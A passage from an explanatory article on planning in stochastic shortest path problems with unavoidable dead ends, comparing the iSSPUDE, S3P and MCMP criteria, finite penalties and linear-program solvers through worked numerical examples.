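If s is not a dead end, P\*(s) is positive, and dividing both sides by it gives

1 = Σ T(s, a, s′) · P\*(s′) / P\*(s)

The terms on the right are never negative and add up to 1, so the new problem uses them as transition probabilities in place of the old ones. It keeps the goals, the initial state and the costs, but drops all dead ends and all actions that do not preserve the best goal probability.

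Suppose a team at base camp can take three routes. From a sheltered camp higher up, the team is certain to reach the summit in two more days. An attempt from an exposed camp takes ten days and succeeds half the time; otherwise, the team dies.

| Route | Days | Original outcomes | Goal probability | Outcomes in the new problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge | 1 | sheltered camp 0.6, exposed camp 0.4 | 0.8 | sheltered camp 0.75, exposed camp 0.25 |
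| Glacier | 2 | sheltered camp 0.8, death 0.2 | 0.8 | sheltered camp 1 |
| Face | 1 | sheltered camp 0.7, death 0.3 | 0.7 | route removed |

For the ridge, the new probability of reaching the sheltered camp is 0.6 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.75, and that of reaching the exposed camp is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.25. An attempt from the exposed camp now succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. No dead ends remain, and the ordinary expected costs are 1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 5 days by the ridge and 2 + 2 = 4 days by the glacier, so the glacier is the best route. Successful climbs by the face take only 3 days, but the new problem does not include that route.

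This works only if the new problem meets both assumptions of the standard theory, and Kolobov proves in his thesis that it does. A proper policy exists because the goal is reachable from every remaining state. A run that never reaches the goal still has infinite cost, because every run in the new problem is possible in the original at the same cost. The best policy in the new problem is therefore proper. In the original problem, the same policy attains the highest probability of reaching the goal, because it uses only preserving actions and never loops forever.

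The problem is harder without the requirement that failure has an infinite cost. Kolobov also considers the same ranking with arbitrary costs, including negative ones, when the planner may use only stationary policies. On a map with no uncertainty where every road gives a reward, a stationary policy that reaches the goal cannot visit the same place twice, because it would then repeat the loop forever. The best policy is therefore the most rewarding path to the goal that never revisits a place. Finding this path is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Kolobov's algorithms for this general case evaluate the stationary policies one by one.

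### Two algorithms with two stages

Kolobov and colleagues give two algorithms for iSSPUDE problems that each solve a Max-Prob problem first and the new SSP second. Infinite-penalty Value Iteration (IVI) applies value iteration over all states in both stages. Unlike GPCI, IVI can start its first stage from any initial values, because whenever the values converge, it searches for loops with false values and corrects them.

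Staged Heuristic Search (SHS) is for problems with a known initial state and tries to avoid looking at most of the others. Its first stage is FRET, the method from 2011, which starts from an estimate of the goal probability that is never too low. The second stage is ordinary heuristic search on the new SSP, with an estimate of cost that is never too high. SHS returns a policy only for the states that this policy can actually visit. (In the thesis, Kolobov calls this method IHS and uses the name SHS for a different algorithm.)

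Other methods for planning with several objectives compute a Pareto set, which contains every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives. Kolobov and colleagues consider this impractical because it takes too much computation. With a strict order of priority, the planner only needs to solve two single-objective problems, one after the other.

### Replacing infinity with a large number

Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that a large enough finite penalty has the same effect as an infinite one. For every problem there is a finite threshold such that, for any penalty D above it, the two criteria have exactly the same optimal policies. They only sketch the proof. As D grows, any policy with less than the best goal probability eventually costs more than the policies that achieve it, because it incurs the penalty more often.

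The full argument is in Kolobov's thesis. A policy's expected cost with the penalty is c + (1 − P) · D, where c is again its average cost before it succeeds or fails. There are finitely many stationary policies, so c always lies between some finite bounds Vmin and Vmax. For the same reason, there is a smallest positive gap δ between the best goal probability and that of a less safe policy. Switching from a less safe policy to a safest one raises c by at most Vmax − Vmin and saves at least δ · D in penalties. The safest policy is therefore cheaper whenever

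D > (Vmax − Vmin) / δ

This proves less than the 2012 theorem. It guarantees that a large D leads to the highest goal probability, but not that the planner then picks the same policy among the safest ones as the infinite-penalty criterion does. The thesis therefore claims only that a large D gives a Max-Prob policy. All the safest policies have the same expected penalty, (1 − P\*) · D, so the finite-penalty planner chooses between them by c. The infinite-penalty criterion leaves out the cost of failed runs before they fail, but c includes it.

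A problem with three states shows what happens at or below the threshold. From the initial state, a risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. A safe action costs 3 and always leads to the goal. With a penalty of D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The two actions tie, so the planner may return either, even though the risky one fails half the time. With D = 3.9, the risky action's expected cost falls to 2.95 and the planner chooses it. With D = 5, it rises to 3.5 and the planner chooses the safe action.

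The actual threshold here is 4. The formula in the thesis gives 6, because it uses 0 as the lower bound on cost when no cost is negative, and (3 − 0) / 0.5 = 6. A penalty above 6 is safe but larger than necessary.

The formula is also hard to use in practice, because finding δ requires comparing the goal probabilities of all policies. Kolobov and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose D, but that a sufficient value is usually easy to guess by looking at the problem. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel object that neither S3P nor tuning the penalty gives a human operator direct control of the balance between safety and efficiency. S3P fixes that balance by putting the probability of success first, and tuning the penalty controls it only implicitly.

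### Which method was faster

If the user can guess a large enough D, the finite penalty can also be used to find a lexicographic policy. Kolobov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 problems from the planning competitions, six from Exploding Blocks World and 15 from Drive. Most of these problems have unavoidable dead ends. Both approaches used versions of LRTDP, along with SixthSense, a method for recognizing dead ends.

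The researchers looked at each problem and chose a penalty that seemed easy to justify. With D = 500, the finite-penalty planner found a policy that was optimal under both criteria on all 21 problems, and it was at least ten times faster than SHS on every one. The difference in memory was sometimes smaller, because on some problems both planners visited nearly all the reachable states.

D = 500 is a fairly small penalty, and a larger one could make the planner much slower unless it recognizes dead ends early. Suppose a dead end has only one action, which costs 1 and leads back to the same state. If the planner's first estimate for this state is 0, each update raises it by 1, so it takes D updates to reach D. Kolobov and colleagues repeated the experiment with D = 500 million, and the running time changed by a factor of at most 1.5. The planner's heuristics recognized most dead ends at once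 and set their cost straight to D, so almost none of them needed the long series of updates. When the researchers switched the heuristics off and started every state at 0, the planner took orders of magnitude longer.

SHS was slowest, relative to the finite-penalty planner, on problems where the goal probability was 1, which had either no dead ends or only avoidable ones. These problems are the worst case for its first stage. If every state can reach the goal with certainty, the only estimate of the goal probability that is never too low is 1 everywhere, so the planner can't use it to skip any states. Although that estimate is already correct, the planner still has to rule out loops that never lead to the goal. It does this by following every action that looks optimal, which here means every action in every reachable state. A milder form of the same problem slows the first stage even when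 the best goal probability is far below 1.

The finite-penalty planner avoids this work because it compares costs, which differ between states even when the goal probabilities do not. The thesis describes the same experiments as a comparison between the finite penalty and Max-Prob planning alone, and it reports the same tenfold difference, so finding the best goal probability was slow enough by itself to account for the gap.

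Kolobov and colleagues point out that SHS, though slower, in effect proves that a proper policy exists, which standard SSP algorithms assume. The finite-penalty planner also doesn't verify that its penalty D is large enough. The researchers could confirm that 500 was enough only by solving the problems with SHS as well. They left open whether infinite-penalty problems are fundamentally harder or only lacked a better search method. Linear programming solves both Max-Prob problems and ordinary SSPs in polynomial time, so infinite-penalty problems don't need more than polynomial time even in the worst case. SHS had no way to skip states when all of them looked equally safe.

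## The 2017 criterion that also counts the cost of failed runs

S3P and iSSPUDE leave failed runs out of the cost. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux include the cost of each failed run up to the point where it enters a dead end. Their criterion, minimum cost given maximum probability (MCMP), still ranks policies by goal probability first, then selects the Max-Prob policy with the lowest expected cost over all runs.

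The argument for the change is that failed runs also use up resources. For example, a rover may use half its battery before it gets stuck. Trevizan and colleagues call their criterion "perhaps even more natural" than the earlier ones because it includes the cost of runs that end in a dead end.

Teichteil-Königsbuch, one of the three, had argued the opposite five years earlier in the S3P paper, complaining that planners using discounted costs take failed runs into account "uselessly (and regrettably)". The paper supported this complaint with grid worlds in which costs continue to accrue after the goal is out of reach. MCMP also leaves out those costs, so it reverses only part of the earlier position.

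### Where the count stops

Let τ be the step at which a run first enters a goal or a dead end. The MCMP cost of a policy is the expected value of

C(s₀, a₀) + C(s₁, a₁) + … + C(s_τ₋₁, a_τ₋₁)

where s₀, s₁, … are the states the run visits and a₀, a₁, … the actions it takes. An MCMP policy minimizes this number among all policies with the highest attainable goal probability from the initial state. The action that takes the run into a dead end counts in full, but nothing the planner does afterwards counts.

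In Teichteil-Königsbuch's four-policy example, the MCMP costs of a1 and a2 are 1.1 and 2.1, compared with goal-costs of 1.05 and 2.05. The MCMP costs are the same whether each step in the dead end costs 1 or 1,000. Both criteria choose a1. They also both choose the glacier from the two safest climbing routes in the previous section. Its MCMP cost is 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 days, and the ridge's is 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.2 days.

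The MCMP cost of a stationary Max-Prob policy is always finite. Such a policy has the best attainable chance of success in every state it visits. Otherwise, switching to a better policy in one of those states would raise the goal probability from the initial state, which is already as high as possible. The policy therefore has some chance of reaching the goal from every visited state that is not a dead end, and the cost is finite for the same reason as the goal-cost.

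Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, defines the stopping point slightly differently, as the first moment when the policy in use has no chance of reaching the goal. For a Max-Prob policy, this is the moment it enters a dead end. For other policies, the two rules can give very different results. For example, one policy in the four-policy example waits forever in the initial state. If waiting costs 1 per step, its cost is infinite under the dead-end rule, because the goal stays reachable and the run never enters a dead end. Under Otsubo's rule, the run fails at step 0 and its cost is zero. The difference is harmless when only Max-Prob policies are compared on cost, but it matters for criteria that also admit less safe policies.

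Stopping at the dead end keeps the cost finite, but it leaves out later spending that the rationale for MCMP would include, such as the power a stranded robot goes on drawing or the cost of fetching it. In grid-II, the extra charges start only when the goal disappears, so MCMP excludes them, as S3P does. For MCMP to count a one-off recovery charge, the modeler would have to include its expected value in the cost of the action that risks the failure. A recovery charge that is the same for every failure would still not affect the choice of policy, because all Max-Prob policies fail equally often.

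### Two plans that succeed equally often

The two criteria can disagree even in a small problem. Suppose a project can follow one of two plans. The staged plan begins with a screening test, which costs 1 and ends the project half the time. If the project passes, it moves to a trial that costs 3. The trial succeeds half the time and otherwise returns the project to screening. The direct plan is a single trial that costs 4, succeeds with probability 1/3, and otherwise ends the project.

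The goal probability P of the staged plan satisfies

P = 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × P)

which gives P = 1/3, the same as for the direct plan. Both plans are therefore Max-Prob policies, and cost decides between them.

Every success under the staged plan takes one or more full rounds of screening and trial, at a cost of 4 per round. A success after one round has probability 1/4, after two rounds 1/16, after three rounds 1/64, and so on. Successful runs take 4/3 rounds on average, so their average cost is 4/3 × 4 = 16/3.

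Failed runs cost much less under this plan. Half of all runs end at the first screening, at a cost of 1. The other failed runs complete at least one full round before the screening that ends them. On average, a failed run goes through 1/3 of a round plus the final screening, so it costs 4/3 + 1 = 7/3.

The expected cost c over all runs satisfies

c = 1 + 1/2 × (3 + 1/2 × c)

so c = 10/3. The two averages give the same result, since 1/3 × 16/3 + 2/3 × 7/3 = 10/3. Under the direct plan, every run costs 4, whether it succeeds or not.

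| Plan | Goal probability | Average cost if it succeeds (S3P) | Average cost if it fails | Average cost over all runs (MCMP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged | 1/3 | 16/3 | 7/3 | 10/3 |
| Direct | 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

S3P selects the direct plan and MCMP selects the staged one. Over 300 projects, either plan produces about 100 successes. The staged plan costs about 1,000 in total and the direct plan about 1,200. S3P counts only the cost of the successful projects, which is about 533 under the staged plan and 400 under the direct plan.

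### What each cost measure rewards

Let K be the average cost of a policy's successful runs and F the average cost of its failed runs up to the dead end. The MCMP cost is

c = P · K + (1 − P) · F

Since all Max-Prob policies have the same P, this formula determines how much extra cost on successful runs a saving on failed runs can justify. With P = 1/3, reducing the cost of each failed run by 1 justifies adding up to 2 to the cost of each successful run. The limit rises to 99 with P = 0.01 and falls to about 0.01 with P = 0.99. The choice between MCMP and S3P therefore matters most when success is unlikely, and matters little when failure is rare, unless failed runs have extremely high costs.

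S3P ignores the cost of failed runs. Suppose a quick plan costs 1 and then leads to either an easy finish or a setback, with probability 1/2 each. The easy finish costs 8 and always succeeds. After a setback, the only option costs 1,000 and succeeds with probability 0.002. The quick plan therefore reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.501. A steady plan costs 14 and also succeeds with probability 0.501.

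The quick plan has a goal-cost of about 11, because successes after a setback are too rare to raise the average much. S3P therefore ranks it above the steady plan. But half of all quick runs incur a cost of 1,000 on a last attempt that almost always fails, which brings the quick plan's average cost over all runs to 505. The planner cannot skip this attempt, since that would lower the goal probability to 0.5. Compared with the steady plan, the quick plan saves about 3 per successful run but costs 491 more on average over all runs. MCMP selects the steady plan.

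The risk in the other direction is limited. If costs are never negative, c is at least P · K, so K is at most c/P. A low MCMP cost therefore limits the average cost of success, but failed runs can cost any amount even when the goal-cost is low.

MCMP is odd in its own way, because it ranks plans higher when their failed runs end early. For example, two routes up Everest might have the same chance of reaching the summit and take the same number of days when the climb succeeds, but fatal accidents happen on the second day on one route and on the ninth day on the other. If the cost is days on the mountain, MCMP ranks the route with the earlier accidents higher. S3P ranks the two equally, which seems closer to what the climbers would think.

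Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (2026), defend averaging over successful runs on similar grounds. They argue that if a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire. The operator cares how often drones fail and how fast the others arrive. Including failed runs in the average creates what they call a failure-seeking bias, because low-cost failures bring the average down.

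In their example, a safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky route costs 5 for the first step, after which the drone crashes with probability 0.6. If it survives, it reaches the goal at a total cost of 25. With a penalty of 10 for a crash, the risky route has an expected cost of

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

so a planner that minimizes expected cost takes the route that is both less safe and slower when it succeeds. A penalty above 11⅔ would reverse the choice.

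This example is a stronger objection to a small finite penalty than to MCMP, which would take the safe route because it has a higher goal probability. The bias can affect MCMP only when goal probabilities are exactly tied. If the alternative to the risky route cost 20 on every run and also succeeded with probability 0.4, MCMP would choose the risky route, because its expected cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13, compared with 20 for the alternative. S3P would choose the alternative because its successful drones arrive sooner.

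The better answer depends on what the cost represents. If it is the time until a drone arrives, and all the drones take off at once, flight time before a crash delays nobody, so S3P has the better measure. If it is fuel, money or a crew's working time, the operator spends it on every run, including failed ones, so MCMP is more accurate.

Effort is another cost of this kind. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) studies how many disturbances, such as gusts of wind that push a drone off course, it takes to make a strategy miss its required probability of success. One of its measures is the expected number of disturbances over all runs, so a disturbance counts even on a run where the drone still reaches its target.

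Time also belongs with these costs if the operator can try again. Suppose that whenever a drone crashes, another takes off from the same place, until one arrives. The expected number of attempts is 1/P, so the expected total cost is c/P. This is 10 for the staged project plan and 12 for the direct one, although the staged plan's successful attempt costs more than the direct plan's. A fixed charge for each lost drone would not change the order, since both plans fail twice on average before they succeed.

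MCMP therefore selects the Max-Prob policy that is best for repeated attempts. However, someone who can actually start over should minimize c/P over all policies, because a policy with a lower chance of success may do better if its attempts have a much lower cost. Both MCMP and S3P exclude such a policy.

### Testing the 2012 theorem about large penalties

The two project plans also test the theorem that a large enough finite penalty D has exactly the same optimal policies as an infinite one. The iSSPUDE class requires every improper policy to have an infinite expected cost, so suppose that each step in the dead end costs 1. All the figures above stay the same, since neither cost measure includes those steps. This cost also makes the finite-penalty planner's estimate for the dead end rise to D.

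Both plans fail with probability 2/3, so their expected costs with the penalty are

staged: 10/3 + 2D/3

direct: 4 + 2D/3

The planner can also give up immediately at a cost of D. The staged plan has a lower expected cost than giving up if D is above 10, and the direct plan does if D is above 12. Giving up halfway through the staged plan, after a successful screening, doesn't help either if D is above 7, because going on has an expected cost of 14/3 + D/3, which is then less than D.

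The planner therefore gives up when D is below 10 and takes the staged plan when D is above 10. With D = 100, the staged plan costs 70 and the direct plan 70⅔. With D = 1,000,000, the difference is still 2/3, because both plans incur the penalty equally often. The direct plan is therefore never optimal. But if the second criterion is the average cost of successful runs, iSSPUDE selects the direct plan, so the theorem is false under that reading.

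Kolobov and colleagues correctly argue that a large D produces a Max-Prob policy. They also conclude that all optimal policies for a large D have the lowest conditional cost, but this does not follow. Here the optimal policy has a conditional cost of 16/3, and the lowest among the Max-Prob policies is 4.

The whole theorem holds if one reads the 2012 formula for the second criterion literally, because the formula also includes costs from runs that later fail. For a Max-Prob policy, the formula gives the MCMP cost, which is 10/3 for the staged plan and 4 for the direct plan, in agreement with the finite penalty. But the paper's algorithms, IVI and SHS, minimize the average cost over successful runs and would return the direct plan. The paper thus uses two different criteria without distinguishing them.

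In the paper's experiments, the two criteria agreed on all 21 benchmark problems, but the theorem does not imply that they will agree on other problems. A user who replaces an infinite penalty with a very large number will in general get an MCMP policy.

A different kind of penalty would lead to S3P instead. Suppose a failed run costs D in total, regardless of the cost accumulated before the failure. The expected cost is then P · K + (1 − P) · D. With D = 100, this is about 68.4 for the staged plan and 68 for the direct plan, and the direct plan still has the lower expected cost for every larger D. A finite D makes planning harder, because failure replaces the accumulated cost with D, so the best action can depend on how much cost has accumulated.

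### When the criteria coincide

If some policy is certain to reach the goal from the initial state, MCMP and S3P have the same optimal policies, because every Max-Prob policy is then proper and has no failed runs. Whether to count the cost of failed runs therefore matters only in problems with unavoidable dead ends.

In such problems, a planner with a large enough finite penalty D returns exactly the MCMP policies. When D is above some threshold, only Max-Prob policies can be optimal, for the reason that Kolobov and colleagues sketch in the 2012 paper. This also rules out giving up while there is still a chance of success, because giving up then lowers the goal probability. The planner chooses among the remaining policies by c, as MCMP does. MCMP can therefore be used when the value of success is very high but nobody wants to specify it.

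MCMP and S3P agree in problems with unavoidable dead ends if failed runs have the same average cost F under every Max-Prob policy. The term (1 − P) · F is then constant, so minimizing c also minimizes K. F is the same for every policy if, for example, the only risk is in a first step that they all share. When F varies, the S3P policy is optimal under MCMP only if the lower cost of its successful runs makes up for any higher cost of its failed runs.

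Another difference is that Teichteil-Königsbuch requires an S3P policy to have the highest goal probability from every state, while MCMP requires it only from the initial state. As long as the model is correct, the planner behaves the same either way. An MCMP policy already has the best chance of success in every state it can visit, and changing its actions in the other states doesn't affect any run.

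If something outside the model moves the agent, for instance if a person picks up a robot and puts it down in another corridor, an S3P policy still gives the safest action there. An MCMP policy may give a poor action or none, so the robot would have to plan again from its new position. But an MCMP planner can ignore states that its policy never visits, which is an advantage when most of a large state space is irrelevant to the task.

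## Computing the policies with linear programs

Solving two linear programs in sequence gives an MCMP policy. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to equations and inequalities between such sums. GPCI and IVI calculate a probability and a cost for every state and derive the policy from them. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* instead uses variables that describe how often the policy takes each action, so the goal probability and the cost are both weighted sums of the same variables.

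### Policies as flow

The variables x(s, a) are occupation measures, the expected number of times a given policy takes action a in state s. In the earlier example, an attempt leads to the goal with probability 0.3, to a dead end with probability 0.2 and back to the same state with probability 0.5. A run makes two attempts on average, so x is 2. The goal probability is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and if each attempt costs 1, the expected cost before reaching the goal or a dead end is 2.

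An occupation measure can exceed 1 wherever a run may return to a state, so it is not a probability, although Grover and colleagues describe it as one. To recover the policy, the planner divides x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s, which gives the probability of choosing action a in s.

Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, explain the variables as a flow. One unit enters at the initial state s₀, and each action divides the flow it carries among the next states according to the transition probabilities. The flow out of a state and the flow into it are

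out(s) = Σ x(s, a), summed over the actions a in s

in(s) = Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s), summed over all states s′ and their actions a′

In an ordinary SSP, all flow that enters a non-goal state also leaves it, and the whole unit of flow ends up in the goals. So out(s) = in(s) for every state except s₀ and the goals, and out(s₀) = in(s₀) + 1. The planner minimizes Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a), the expected total cost. This formulation dates from 1963.

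### The two programs

The 2017 paper prints its first program, which finds the highest goal probability, with the same equalities. Adding them up shows that they cannot represent unavoidable dead ends. Every action leads to exactly one next state, so the total flow into all states equals the total flow out of the non-goal states. Call this total X and the flow into the goals F. The flow into the non-goal states is X − F, and the sum of the equalities is X − (X − F) = 1, so F = 1. Only proper policies satisfy these constraints, and if there are none, the program has no solution.

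Inequalities solve the problem. The first program is then:

maximize Σ in(g), summed over the goals g

subject to

out(s) − in(s) ≤ 0 for every state s except s₀ and the goals

out(s₀) − in(s₀) ≤ 1

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Its maximum is P\*, the highest goal probability from s₀. The second program keeps these constraints and adds one:

minimize Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a), summed over all states and actions

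subject to the constraints above and Σ in(g) = P\*

In *α-MCMP*, Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2023) write the cost program with inequalities, as do Grover and colleagues. The inequalities allow flow to enter a state and stay there, which Crispino and colleagues interpret as giving up at no cost.

Although surrender is free, the last constraint ensures that flow stops only in dead ends. If some flow stopped in a state from which the goal was still reachable, sending it on would raise the flow into the goals above P\*, which is impossible because P\* is the maximum. If actions in dead ends have a positive cost, flow stops as soon as it reaches one, so the minimum is exactly the MCMP cost.

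### A problem with three states

Consider an initial state s₀, a goal and a dead end. The only action in the dead end costs 1 and leads back to it. There are three actions in s₀:

| Action | Cost | To the goal | To the dead end | Back to s₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Let x_a, x_b and x_c be the occupation measures of these actions, and x_d that of the action in the dead end. The flow out of s₀ is x_a + x_b + x_c and the flow back into it is 0.6x_b, so the constraint for s₀ is

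x_a + 0.4x_b + x_c ≤ 1

The constraint for the dead end always holds, because at least as much flow enters as leaves. If the constraint were an equality, no flow could enter the dead end from s₀. All three actions risk entering it, so the planner could not use any of them.

The first program maximizes 0.75x_a + 0.3x_b + 0.5x_c. Multiplying the constraint for s₀ by 0.75 gives

0.75x_a + 0.3x_b + 0.75x_c ≤ 0.75

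The goal flow is smaller than the left-hand side by 0.25x_c, so it cannot exceed 0.75. It reaches 0.75 exactly when x_c = 0 and x_a + 0.4x_b = 1, so P\* = 0.75.

The second program minimizes 3x_a + x_b + x_c + x_d over these solutions. Substituting x_a = 1 − 0.4x_b and x_c = 0 turns the cost into 3 − 0.2x_b + x_d. This is smallest when x_b takes its maximum value, 2.5, and x_d is zero. The planner therefore repeats b until the run ends, which takes 2.5 attempts and costs 2.5 on average. Action a is equally safe but costs 3.

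### Why a deterministic policy is enough

The first program has solutions other than these two policies. For example, x_a = 0.5 and x_b = 1.25 also give a goal flow of 0.75. These values correspond to a randomized policy that chooses a with probability 0.5/1.75 = 2/7 on every visit to s₀ and b otherwise. Its cost is 2.75, halfway between the costs of the two deterministic policies.

If x_d is 0, the points (x_a, x_b, x_c) that satisfy the constraints form a pyramid with four corners. The corner where all three variables are 0 corresponds to giving up immediately. The other three correspond to always taking a, always taking b, and always taking c. The Max-Prob policies lie on the edge between the corners for a and b. Cost changes at a constant rate along this edge, so one of its ends costs no more than any point between them.

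The same reasoning works for larger problems. The solutions with the highest goal flow form a face of the set of all possible flows, just as an edge or a side is a face of a pyramid. If costs are positive, some corner of that face has the lowest cost on the face, and every corner of a face is also a corner of the whole set.

Counting positive variables shows that corners are deterministic. If stopping in a state counts as a further variable, there is one flow equation per state. A corner can't have more positive variables than there are equations for the states the flow visits. Each visited state also needs at least one positive variable, since the flow must either leave or stop there. So each visited state has exactly one, either a single action or a stop.

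The requirement on goal flow adds an equation, which could allow a solution to use two actions in one state. This doesn't happen when the required probability is P\*, because the solutions that meet it form a face of the feasible set, and the corners of a face are also corners of the whole set. When the required probability is below P\*, the equation can cut through the middle of the set and create new corners where the policy is random. Grover and colleagues require a given probability of breaking a strategy, which may be below the maximum, and they note that their linear program returns a randomized policy.

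### One number or many

S3P does not fit this scheme as easily. Roche and colleagues point out that the average cost of successful runs is a ratio that is not linear in the occupation measures. Its numerator counts the cost of a step only if the run later succeeds, which depends on what the policy does afterwards.

With the goal probability fixed at its maximum, this difficulty has a solution. A Max-Prob policy succeeds from any state s that it visits with probability P\*(s), so the planner can weight each step by this number. The S3P policy then minimizes

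Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a) · P\*(s) / P\*(s₀)

subject to the same constraints as in the second program.

The staged project plan from the previous section shows how the weighting works. On average, a project goes through 4/3 screenings, which cost 1 each, and 2/3 trials, which cost 3 each. The chance of eventual success is 1/3 before a screening and 2/3 before a trial. Weighting the expected costs by these chances gives 4/3 × 1 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 3 × 2/3 = 16/9. Dividing by the overall goal probability of 1/3 gives 16/3, the average cost of a successful project.

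So MCMP needs only P\*(s₀) from the first stage, while S3P may need P\*(s) for every state that any Max-Prob policy can reach. The difference hardly matters for a small problem, since GPCI calculates all these values anyway, but it does matter when a search could find one Max-Prob policy without examining the others.

Work on S3P-like objectives has continued separately in formal verification. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) minimize the expected number of steps in successful runs among policies that maximize the probability of reaching the target. They compared a prototype with model checkers that optimize only this probability, using frozen lake, a standard reinforcement learning exercise.

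### Searching in the space of flows

A linear program with a variable for every action in every reachable state soon becomes too large. The 2016 paper introduced i-dual, a heuristic search that builds the program piece by piece.

The search starts with only the initial state. In each round, it adds the actions of the frontier states that currently receive flow, along with the states these actions lead to. The new states become temporary goals, and flow that enters one incurs an estimate of the remaining cost. The planner then solves the linear program for this partial problem and repeats these steps until no flow ends in a temporary goal. The policy is then complete, and it is optimal if the estimates were never too high, because every option left out would cost at least as much as the program assumed.

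This resembles A\*, the classical search algorithm for routes without uncertainty, which also adds the cost so far to an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. Unlike A\*, the planner computes the cost so far with a linear program, which allows for loops. It keeps one linear program in memory and extends it, so each round can start from the previous solution.

The original i-dual used a finite penalty, giving each state an extra variable for flow that escaped from it at a cost of D. For MCMP, escape is free and the search runs twice, first to maximize the flow that reaches the goal and then to minimize cost.

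Suppose the three-state problem had a fourth action, e, which costs 1 and leads to a state w from which thousands of further states are reachable. The true goal probability from w is 0.6, but the planner's optimistic estimate is 1, as it is for any state not yet recognized as a dead end. In the first stage, this estimate exceeds the 0.75 available through a or b, so the search has to explore the states reachable from w until the estimate drops.

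The second stage starts again from s₀ and needs only the first stage's result, 0.75. Suppose the estimate of the remaining cost from w is 4, so that going through e costs at least 5. Even if w led to the goal with certainty, the lowest-cost way to use it would be to take e half the time and c half the time, giving a goal probability of 0.75 at a cost of 3. Since b costs only 2.5, the search never sends flow to w and does not explore anything beyond it.

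The first stage is thus harder, for the same reason that slowed SHS down. In the second stage, cost estimates should also account for runs that fail. Many heuristics estimate the cost of the cheapest route to the goal, but a run that fails early may cost less. These estimates can therefore be too high, and the search may then discard the best policy.

### How fast it is

In the 2016 experiments on problems with cost constraints, i-dual search needed up to two orders of magnitude less time and memory than solving the full linear program.

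For MCMP, the 2017 paper reports a speed-up of up to one order of magnitude over the best methods of the time.

### Adding cost constraints

Occupation measures make it easy to limit other costs. If C_j is a second kind of cost, such as fuel, and u_j is the most that the policy may use on average, the constraint is

Σ x(s, a) · C_j(s, a) ≤ u_j

The 2017 paper extends MCMP in this way. The constraint has to go into both programs, because if it were only in the second, the first might find a goal probability that no policy within the limit can reach. The limits then come first in priority, goal probability second and the main cost third.

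In the three-state problem, suppose that a uses 4 units of fuel, each attempt with b uses 2, and c uses 1. A run may use at most 3 units on average. Always taking a uses 4 units, and repeating b uses 2.5 × 2 = 5 because it takes 2.5 attempts on average. So c is the only action the planner can always take within the limit, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.5.

A randomized policy does better. Taking a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3 uses 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3 units on average and succeeds with probability 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 2/3. This is the best policy within the limit. The fuel constraint cuts off the corners for a and b and creates new ones, so the argument for deterministic policies no longer applies.

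Two thirds of the runs under this policy use 4 units, more than the limit. That is acceptable for a fleet that shares a fuel budget, but not for a single vehicle with a 3-unit tank. The 2016 paper explains that its constraints apply to averages because a limit on every run would rule out most policies. If a policy can return to a state, some runs will do so any number of times. A modeler who needs a limit on every run can include the remaining fuel in the state, but this makes the problem much larger.

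The 2016 version also required a separate dead-end penalty for each kind of cost, since a failed run had to count as some amount of fuel and some amount of money. MCMP avoids this by counting the fuel and money the run used before it entered the dead end.

### Faster solvers since 2024

Later work has mostly returned to methods that calculate a cost for each state. These, too, correspond to a linear program. It has a variable V(s) for each state, with V = 0 at the goals, and maximizes V(s₀) subject to

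V(s) ≤ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) for every action a in s

This program and the flow program for an ordinary SSP are duals, meaning each can be derived from the other and both have the same optimal value.

*Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) uses this program to speed up the search algorithm iLAO\*. When iLAO\* examines a state, it adds all of that state's actions, which amounts to adding all of their constraints. But most actions are never good enough to affect the result. The paper's algorithm, CG-iLAO\*, starts with only the actions that look best and adds another when the current values violate that action's constraint. It tracks which values have changed so that it can find these violations with little computation.

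CG-iLAO\* considered between 43% and 65% of the actions that iLAO\* did. It was up to three times faster than iLAO\* and up to eight times faster than LRTDP. The experiments handled dead ends with a finite penalty, but according to the paper, the technique is compatible with S3P. With a large enough penalty, it also produces MCMP policies.

For problems with cost constraints, *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) presents CARL, an algorithm that gives each limited cost a weight, adds the weighted costs to the main cost, and solves the resulting SSP without constraints. CARL raises a weight if the policy exceeds the corresponding limit and lowers it if the policy stays below. At the right weights, several deterministic policies may tie for the lowest weighted total, and CARL combines them into one policy that respects the limits.

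In the fuel example, the right penalty is 1/12 of goal probability per unit of fuel. Action a then scores 0.75 − 4/12 and action c scores 0.5 − 1/12, both equal to 5/12, while repeating b scores only 1/3. Mixing a and c in the proportion 2 to 1 uses exactly 3 units of fuel on average.

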